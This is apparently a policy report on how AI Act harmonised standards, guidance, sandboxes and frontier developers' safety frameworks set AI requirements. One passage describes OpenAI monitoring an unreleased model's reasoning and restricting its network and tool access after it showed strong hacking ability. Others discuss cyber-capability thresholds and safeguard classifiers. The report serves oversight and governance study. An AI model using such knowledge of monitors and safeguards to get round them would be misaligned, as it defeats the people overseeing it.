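The replacement is EN 18286:2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard did not skip that step. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. By then, JTC 21 had existed for more than five years. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that EN 18286 was the first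 harmonised standard for the AI Act and that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

EN 18286 will help the triage company organise its work, but it does not specify how accurate the company's model must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* adds that it addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But the presumption covers only Article 17, so an authority could accept that the company had the required procedures and still find the model's accuracy inadequate under Article 15.

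Before the Commission cited EN 18286, the EU had already postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 months for listed high-risk uses, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. According to the preamble, this was mainly because the standards and other compliance aids were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

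The delay protects companies from having to guess what the law requires. A firm of 20 people would have found it hard to design a compliant model in 2026 without a standard on risk management, accuracy or data. But the arrangement also gives private drafters influence that nobody intended. Parliament and the member states had set a date for the protections to begin, and a committee that answers to neither helped push it back. If late standards can keep postponing duties, companies that dislike a duty will have a reason to delay its standard. The Omnibus reduces that incentive by fixing new dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready.

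The delay could have effects that outlast it. Under the Act's grace period, a type of system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that one lawfully sold unit qualifies the whole type. If the triage company sold its model to a single hospital in July 2028, it could keep selling the same version to private hospitals for years, though the Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Medical-device law would still apply, but the company would have a reason to avoid redesigning the model, even to make it safer, because a significant change would end the exemption.

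The Omnibus also changes who writes the details for products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where those laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for the products concerned. It should also ask the standards bodies for combined standards that help companies meet both sets of rules. Those standards are supposed to build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which are unfinished. The triage company may therefore wait longer than others for a document that covers everything it has to do.

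### Why the Commission has not written the details itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission issue its own technical requirements, called common specifications, if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that do not adequately protect fundamental rights. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least as good.

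The missed deadline appeared to give the European Commission grounds to use this power, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It said it valued the standards process because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and other groups, and it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. If the standards came too late, it could fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review.

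Expertise is a good reason to be cautious about having regulators write detailed requirements. A dozen officials can review a set of drafts, but writing detailed requirements in ten areas would take far more people, and Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at reviewing than at writing. Common specifications could also have weakened JTC 21, since experts might have stopped volunteering their time if they expected the Commission to replace their text.

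This argument applies less to value judgements. The Commission can decide that children need a separate limit on misses, or that cost alone cannot excuse leaving out a safeguard, without knowing more about neural networks than JTC 21 does. It could put a few such decisions into a short common specification and leave the test methods to the committee. Representatives of the member states would vote on the text, and anyone could read it. The Commission prefers guidance, which is quicker to issue but does not bind the courts or give companies a presumption of conformity.

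### Who sits on the committee

The more the law leaves to JTC 21, the more the committee's membership matters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted a corporate majority on the committee. Its July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman described AI standard-setting as dominated by a few large companies. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In those results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

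The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different counts. Corporate Europe Observatory sorted members by the organisations they work for. In the questionnaire, experts in the working groups reported which interests they represented, so the result depended on their own descriptions and on who chose to answer. The Commission gave no response rate.

Consultants and freelancers could account for much of the difference. A self-employed consultant who works mainly for a software company might appear as corporate in the first count and independent in the second. Corporate Europe Observatory evidently sees this as a problem, because it asked in its complaint for consultants to disclose their clients.

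Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. The membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no official statistics. The claims of a corporate majority and a non-corporate majority could both be accurate under their own definitions.

Even a more accurate count of participants would be a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an expert to attend every meeting, while a charity may have one person following several committees. The Commission acknowledges that the long process and the cost of taking part hold back the groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment, although EU grants cover much of their expense. The environmental coalition seems mostly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions. The small drafting group of 2025 probably increased the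 advantage of experts who could give the most time, because it drew on people who were already active.

However, organisations other than large technology companies also hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. National standards bodies cast the final vote, when there is one.

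Giving small businesses a strong role does not remove the conflict of interest over acceptable risk, because small firms gain when the limit is loose and compliance is cheap to prove. The Commission's examples of active civil society groups include organisations for children's rights and equality, but none for patients.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. This argument is persuasive for test methods and data formats, but much less so for deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

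### How much of the drafting the public may see

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to apply rules to JTC 21 like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on new laws. Experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents would become public, and the membership would have to be balanced. The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that make AI systems.

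That objection applies to only part of the proposal. The Commission could ask for disclosure without excluding anyone, and disclosure is arguably most useful when people with a conflict of interest stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards. Under the two organisations' current rules, working documents stay within the participating bodies. Their code of conduct also says that participants should not reveal who said what without consent.

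The dispute depends partly on *Public.Resource.Org*, a March 2024 Court of Justice ruling. The court decided that the public interest in free access to the law overrides the usual grounds for keeping harmonised standards confidential, so the Commission must disclose them on request. The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and drafts, agendas and minutes never become part of EU law. It also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

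On this reading, a patient could obtain the final accuracy standard but not the minutes explaining why the committee chose a particular limit. The public enquiry lets outsiders see and comment on the draft, but not learn which members argued for what. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, noted that the court had not decided whether the same public interest covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to find out how the Commission could legally demand more openness.

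The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration by the European Commission. Her summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which the Ombudsman published two days later, opens with that request.

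The decision clears the Commission of failing in its administrative duties, but it does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21 or whether a private committee should be the one to decide what risk is acceptable. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission has limited control over two private organisations.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed legislation that could go further by reforming EU standard-setting as a whole. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform would place new transparency duties on standards bodies, strengthen their obligation to involve civil society, and make standards under EU law free to read. It would also clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the Commission could set binding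 deadlines and send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI.

The Commission expects these changes to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. That would still be slow for AI, and faster drafting could leave less time for the groups that already struggle to keep up. The Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

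## Who tells a developer what an unclear requirement means?

Most of the AI Act's standards are unfinished, so a company that cannot tell what the law requires has to look elsewhere for an answer. Explaining a requirement is a separate task from writing or enforcing it, although one body may do all three. The answer can come from official guidelines, a help desk, a notified body, an enforcement decision, a court or a regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

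### What companies found unclear

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations for *European AI Standards*. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 staff and included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and firms in healthcare, finance, manufacturing, transport and legal services.

Some companies could not tell whether their products were high-risk. Makers of engineering simulations, for instance, did not know whether their software would change category if it went from helping with design to controlling equipment. A healthcare company knew that medical-device law covered its imaging tools, but was unsure what would change once it added a language component. Companies that build on someone else's model had trouble telling where their own duties ended. Legal technology firms struggled to reconcile the Act's logging duties with professional secrecy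 laws, which differ between member states.

Companies also did not know what evidence would count, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating its performance an assessor would accept.

One set of estimates put compliance at about €100,000 a year for staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. These figures cover all compliance, and the study does not separate out the share caused by unclear rules. Most interviewees thought a company typically needs 12 months to implement a single standard. Uncertainty about unpublished standards was one of three reasons it takes this long, along with scarce resources and competing business priorities.

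The authors have a stake in the subject. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel works there. Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. A testing company gains from strict requirements and an investor from light ones, so the direction of any bias is unclear, but the cost estimates deserve some caution. The list of unclear points is more reliable, because anyone can check whether the Act resolves them. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on 15 interviews and a workshop that autumn, also found broad support for the Act's aims alongside worries about applying it, especially its provisions on human oversight.

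### Who answers, and how far a company can rely on it

| Channel | Who answers | When | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | European Commission | Often late, then available to everyone at once | No, but authorities will probably follow it |
| Help desk | Experts working with the EU's AI Office, or a national authority | On request | No |
| Sandbox | National authority | Over the course of a trial | Only in part |
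| Notified body | The assessor that a company hires | During certification | Its decision does; its comments do not |
| Enforcement | AI Office or national authority | After a suspected breach | Yes, for that company, unless a court overturns it |
| Court ruling | EU Court of Justice | After a dispute | Yes, for everyone |

Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. A company cannot ask it a question directly, because a national court normally has to refer the question during a case. The high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so a ruling on how accurate a triage model must be is probably years away.

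Help desks are much easier to reach. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk opened in October 2025. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, a company can write to the desk in any official EU language about matters such as its role, its deadlines or the classification of its system, and receives the answer by email. When the desk opened, RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* cautioned that its speed and reliability were untested. Germany's Federal Network Agency runs its own desk for small firms. The law firm Härting warns that the agency's information is not binding and that the agency accepts no legal liability for it.

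In a sandbox, the authority can base its answer on the system itself. It agrees a plan with the company, supervises the work and writes an exit report. Under the Commission's detailed rules of 10 November 2026, whose preamble appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption of conformity. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies should still take the exit report "positively into account". Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities also cannot fine a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith.

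A notified body's opinion matters most to a company that needs its certificate. The body can explain what evidence it expects, but Article 31 of the Act forbids it to offer consultancy that might conflict with its independence. Some of the companies Kilian and colleagues interviewed feared slow and inconsistent certification because they had already experienced both under medical-device law.

Enforcement also clarifies the law, though too late for the company concerned. The AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The first test of these powers came that autumn, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU,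 and how each company had changed its safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Other frontier developers can learn from these questions what the Commission wants to know, but they would need a published decision to learn what it would accept as an adequate response.

### What has become clearer since March 2025

The Commission has made the most progress on clarifying which systems count as high-risk. It missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines and published a draft on 19 May. Eglovitch reports that the part on listed uses alone runs to 148 pages. Its worked examples address the kind of uncertainty the interviewees described. But Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft on 12 November, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it.

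Guidelines on the Act's transparency duties appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026, more than three months after the duties began. They resolve some practical questions. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) gives the example of a brand that hires an advertising agency. The brand is not a deployer if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI, but it probably is if it selects the tools.

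The code of practice for general-purpose models includes a commitment on who inside a frontier developer is responsible for systemic risk. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a report that interprets this commitment from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

From December 2027, certain deployers of listed high-risk systems will have to assess how the systems affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission is consulting on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try it out. Once the template is final, these deployers must use it, whereas guidelines are not binding.

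Progress on sandboxes has been slower. The deadline for each member state to have one running has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 it published guidelines based on that experience.

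Other countries were still preparing sandboxes in the second half of 2026. Ireland's AI law, in force since 31 July, provides for them. In September the Czech standards agency was still asking organisations what they wanted from a sandbox, according to Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*. On 4 December the member states agreed a recommendation on sandboxes for innovative products of all kinds. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the recommendation as non-binding.

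Of the problems that Kilian and colleagues reported, classification therefore has a draft answer, but it is still largely unclear what counts as evidence of accuracy or robustness and how to handle the overlap with medical-device law.

### Three questions from the triage company

Suppose the triage company also wants to sell clinics a simpler product, which transcribes what patients say and suggests an appointment, and needs to know whether it is high-risk. The draft guidelines are free and answer much of this question. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, they exclude tools that manage medical appointments or transcribe emergency calls, but could cover a chatbot that assesses how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help. A product that offers everyone the next free slot would probably be excluded. If it gave patients with chest pain an earlier slot than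 patients with a sprained ankle, it would be closer to triage, and the company would need advice on its particular design.

Next, a hospital retrains the original model on its own records, and the company wants to know who is now responsible for its accuracy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a deployer that modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. The Act does not settle whether this retraining is enough to shift those duties to the hospital. The company could ask the Service Desk, which handles questions about an organisation's role. Its emailed reply might help the company and the hospital agree on a contract, but it would not bind an authority or a court if the two later disagreed.

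The company also has to decide whether 299 critical cases without a miss, all from one hospital, are enough to show that the model's accuracy is "appropriate". General guidelines are unlikely to settle this, because the answer depends on that hospital's patients and records. In a sandbox, the authority could settle it, because it would see both before replying. If the model is a medical device, the authority responsible for devices could also take part, and the notified body would have the exit report when it decided on the certificate.

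If the company's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the duties for listed uses will begin four months later, and those for medical devices a year later. The hospital takes more than three and a half months to see 299 critical patients. If the model falls under the listed uses, the company would have almost no time to correct any fault the trial revealed.

### Taking advice from the enforcer

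Early advice helps small firms most, because they seldom have their own lawyers. Kilian and colleagues recommend that the AI Office and national authorities keep up a dialogue with companies, as BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, does in some of its work. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that sandboxes for financial technology, which involve similar contact with regulators, reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment.

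A regulator may become reluctant to act against a company it has advised. Suppose an authority tells the triage company that 299 cases are enough, and the model later misses critically ill children at several hospitals. To order a correction, the authority would have to admit that its advice was wrong. The authority may also want its sandbox to produce successful products. The Commission's rules list competitiveness among the aims of sandboxes and let authorities consider it when they choose participants.

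In some countries the same institution advises companies and enforces the rules. Germany's Federal Network Agency answers small firms' questions and is also the central supervisory and complaints authority for the AI Act. Its answers are non-binding, which leaves it free to enforce the Act but gives firms less certainty. Advice that a company can rely on will always restrict the regulator to some extent.

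Some reluctance to punish is fair, since a company that honestly followed official advice does not deserve a fine. Article 57 sensibly protects such a company from fines but still lets the authority correct or stop the system. Patients need the faulty model fixed or withdrawn, whether or not anyone is fined. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that the recommendation of 4 December also calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm.

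Competition between countries is harder to control. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. The Commission wants member states to recognise one another's results, so a lenient exit report from one country could make certification easier in another. To limit this risk, the Commission's rules require authorities to apply common criteria and use shared templates where these exist. The Commission and the European AI Board, which brings the member states together, should also evaluate the sandboxes, and may have an independent body do this.

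Publishing exit reports would be a better check, because rival companies and patients' groups could see what each authority had accepted. It would also help firms that never get a place in a sandbox, which will be most firms if other sandboxes are as small as Spain's. But Article 57, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, allows publication only if both the participant and the authority agree, so either can keep an embarrassingly lenient report private.

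A certifier that gives advice has a more direct conflict of interest. If a notified body helped the triage company design its accuracy test, it would later be judging its own work, for a client that pays its fees. The ban on consultancy addresses this, but the Commission also encourages authorities to involve notified bodies in sandboxes, so that these bodies learn early about new systems and testing methods. According to the preamble to the Commission's rules, this involvement should not compromise their tasks or their compliance with the Act's requirements, which include the ban. As a precaution, a different notified body could decide on the certificate, although that might be difficult where few are qualified to assess medical AI.

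There is little evidence yet on whether any of these safeguards work. The financial-technology studies, as Marcelin describes them, cover legal uncertainty and investment, not whether regulators became more lenient towards the firms they had advised or whether customers came to more harm. Spain's guidelines show that a sandbox can produce advice for other companies, but not that the 12 systems became safer. An evaluator could investigate this by comparing how often authorities later order corrections from former participants and from similar companies that did not take part.

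## What do frontier developers specify for themselves?

The triage company has to find out what accuracy an authority will accept as "appropriate". Frontier developers, however, largely decide for themselves what is acceptable when it comes to the most severe risks from general-purpose models. They publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since built legal duties around the frameworks.

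### How a framework works

Most frameworks are based on what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers stricter safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

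The developer then needs a way to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company began asking staff to argue instead, from all the available evidence, that a model is still far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Testers can now use their best methods, but outsiders can no longer compare a result with a test the company chose before it knew the score.

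Anthropic's safeguards for the weapons threshold include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also rewards outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development and release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from rivals' models. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases and, with the chief executive, proposes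 changes, which the board must approve.

Google DeepMind also decides internally. A designated body inside the company must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies. A review of the latest version of the company's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes that outsiders have few ways to hold the company accountable.

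OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used its framework in August 2026, when tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed a large advance in hacking ability. Within days, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of the model's written reasoning for signs of risky behaviour. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

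A regulator would have struggled to write and enforce new requirements that quickly. OpenAI also showed caution by acting before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But the company had written the threshold, run the tests, judged the results and chosen the safeguards itself. Outsiders knew of the problem because OpenAI announced it.

### Three approaches to cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how the three leading developers define dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's definitions come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the company repeated the higher one when it announced the Astra results. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that its makers do not yet know about.

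| Developer | When a model crosses the threshold | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | It finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction | What the model can do |
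| Google DeepMind | It gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm would follow |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | – |

Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards for later. The company dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version did not restore it. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but under this policy no result would oblige it to add safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply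 with regulation, does sort cyber risks into tiers.

These differences can change the outcome for the same model. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. To compare such thresholds, they convert them into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (*N*) by the probability of success (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

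Added harm = *N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀

Suppose that, without AI, criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of one type a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $450 million. Google DeepMind would then have to decide whether the additional $250 million is "severe". OpenAI, under its own definition, would ask only whether the model could automate the attacks.

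Anterola and colleagues also adjust the figure for how the developer releases the model. They give a higher multiplier to a model whose weights anyone can download than to one available only through the company's servers, because people can remove the safeguards from a copy they download.

The method shows which assumptions matter, but it cannot yet produce a reliable number. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The success rates and multipliers are the authors' own illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to propose any figure for biological weapons. They conclude that a common threshold is feasible for the kind of attack OpenAI rates as High, but not yet for the Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

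More broadly, they find that developers have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and often test for them with private methods. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether one company is stricter than another. A company with a weak threshold can claim much the same commitment to safety as its rivals, which puts pressure on those rivals to weaken their own thresholds.

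### Laws that rest on company documents

Governments first secured frameworks from developers by agreement. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's count that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and eight state conditions for halting development.

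Later laws required some of what developers had specified for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation in the EU, California and New York.

| Instrument | What government fixes | What the company decides | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Only what companies agreed to: publish a framework with thresholds | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Damage to reputation |
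| EU code of practice (2025) | Four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation. The framework goes to the AI Office | Risk levels, what counts as acceptable, and most safeguards | The AI Office can act if the company has broken the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Definition of catastrophic risk, topics to cover, publication, incident reports | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
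| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU code prescribes the most content, because it names the risks and requires developers to write down criteria for accepting them. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show some other way that it meets the AI Act. The two state laws set a severity threshold by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law sets an acceptable probability for such a harm, so the developer still chooses that part of the risk acceptance criterion.

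California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that promises to pause development above a stated test score can clearly break that promise, but it could hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" pausing. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less, unless regulators also require a minimum level of detail.

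Companies can also choose which of their documents regulators can enforce. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the definitions in SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Anyone who wants to know what California can enforce against Anthropic also has to read those documents, which may contain different commitments from the better-known policy.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against a company whose statements mislead its customers, even if no law required those statements. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. If a developer claims to monitor its models for attacks and does not, the agency could treat the claim as deceptive.

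This power applies to every company that advertises its safety, including those too small for the state laws. But it covers only what companies say. A developer that openly sets a dangerously high threshold and sticks to it has not misled anyone. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally issues an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. The probe has not yet shown whether vague safety promises are precise enough to count as misleading.

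### What the US government tests itself

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gives federal agencies a direct role in testing. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had until 1 August to design classified benchmarks for models' hacking ability and to decide which models to cover. By the same date they were to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

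The order uses the government's intelligence about attackers, and keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to do well on it. But the public cannot see how hard the test is or how a model did. More importantly, the order imposes no formal safety requirements, so a developer could learn that its model is unusually good at breaking into power stations and still release it.

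The order also covers much less than the companies' frameworks. It focuses on cybersecurity and gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that has tested models for safety more generally. The White House accord of September 2026, which deals with outside auditors, is voluntary too. Federal policy on risks such as biological weapons therefore still depends mainly on what developers choose to specify.

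### How good the frameworks are

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

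All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and at least one scored zero on consulting others about it. Many used words such as "severe" without giving any measurable condition. So even where the law lets companies set the limit, they have often not stated one.

Developers can fairly reply that the science is young, which would explain their low scores for analysing risk, where even the best practices combined reached only 39 per cent. It does not explain their scores for governance, where the best practices combined reached 75 per cent but the median was 20 per cent. Companies have known for decades how to appoint a senior risk officer or involve internal auditors, yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

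SaferAI's scores are based on what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers recorded whether a commitment existed without judging how good it was. One of them had also helped write the framework they used as the ideal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their documents, so the ranking may have changed.

### Fast rules and competitive pressure

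The best argument for letting developers specify their own safety requirements is speed. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that researchers could need decades to understand AI risks as well as engineers understand those of older industries. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them as problems appear, much as they do with their products. If he is right, critics should focus less on rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, but his standard is still useful for judging the company.

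Anthropic does well on frequency of revision, having issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year. Some changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026, for instance, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. Others relaxed a rule that the company had found inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be true, but a regulator would have asked for evidence before agreeing to the change.

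Developers have a weaker record on open questions. Anthropic identified the missing cyber threshold as unfinished work, then deleted the cyber category instead of setting a threshold.

The most important change was to Anthropic's commitment to pause development. Its original policy required it to halt if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that in the February 2026 version, the company said it would not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

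Anthropic's policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it has not committed to one. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. A binding limit would matter most in that situation, and no single company can supply one.

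Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also spread good practice, because a company that adopts it attracts staff and customers, which pushes others to copy it. The spread of frameworks to twelve developers is some evidence for this. But publishing a framework costs little compared with delaying a profitable model, and the scores suggest that companies copied the format more readily than the strongest commitments.

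A threshold can leave a lot to the company's judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, among other things, progress runs at double the earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

That autumn Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold already looked crossed. By 10 November, Anthropic had changed its share prospectus from saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold to saying it "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat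 en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

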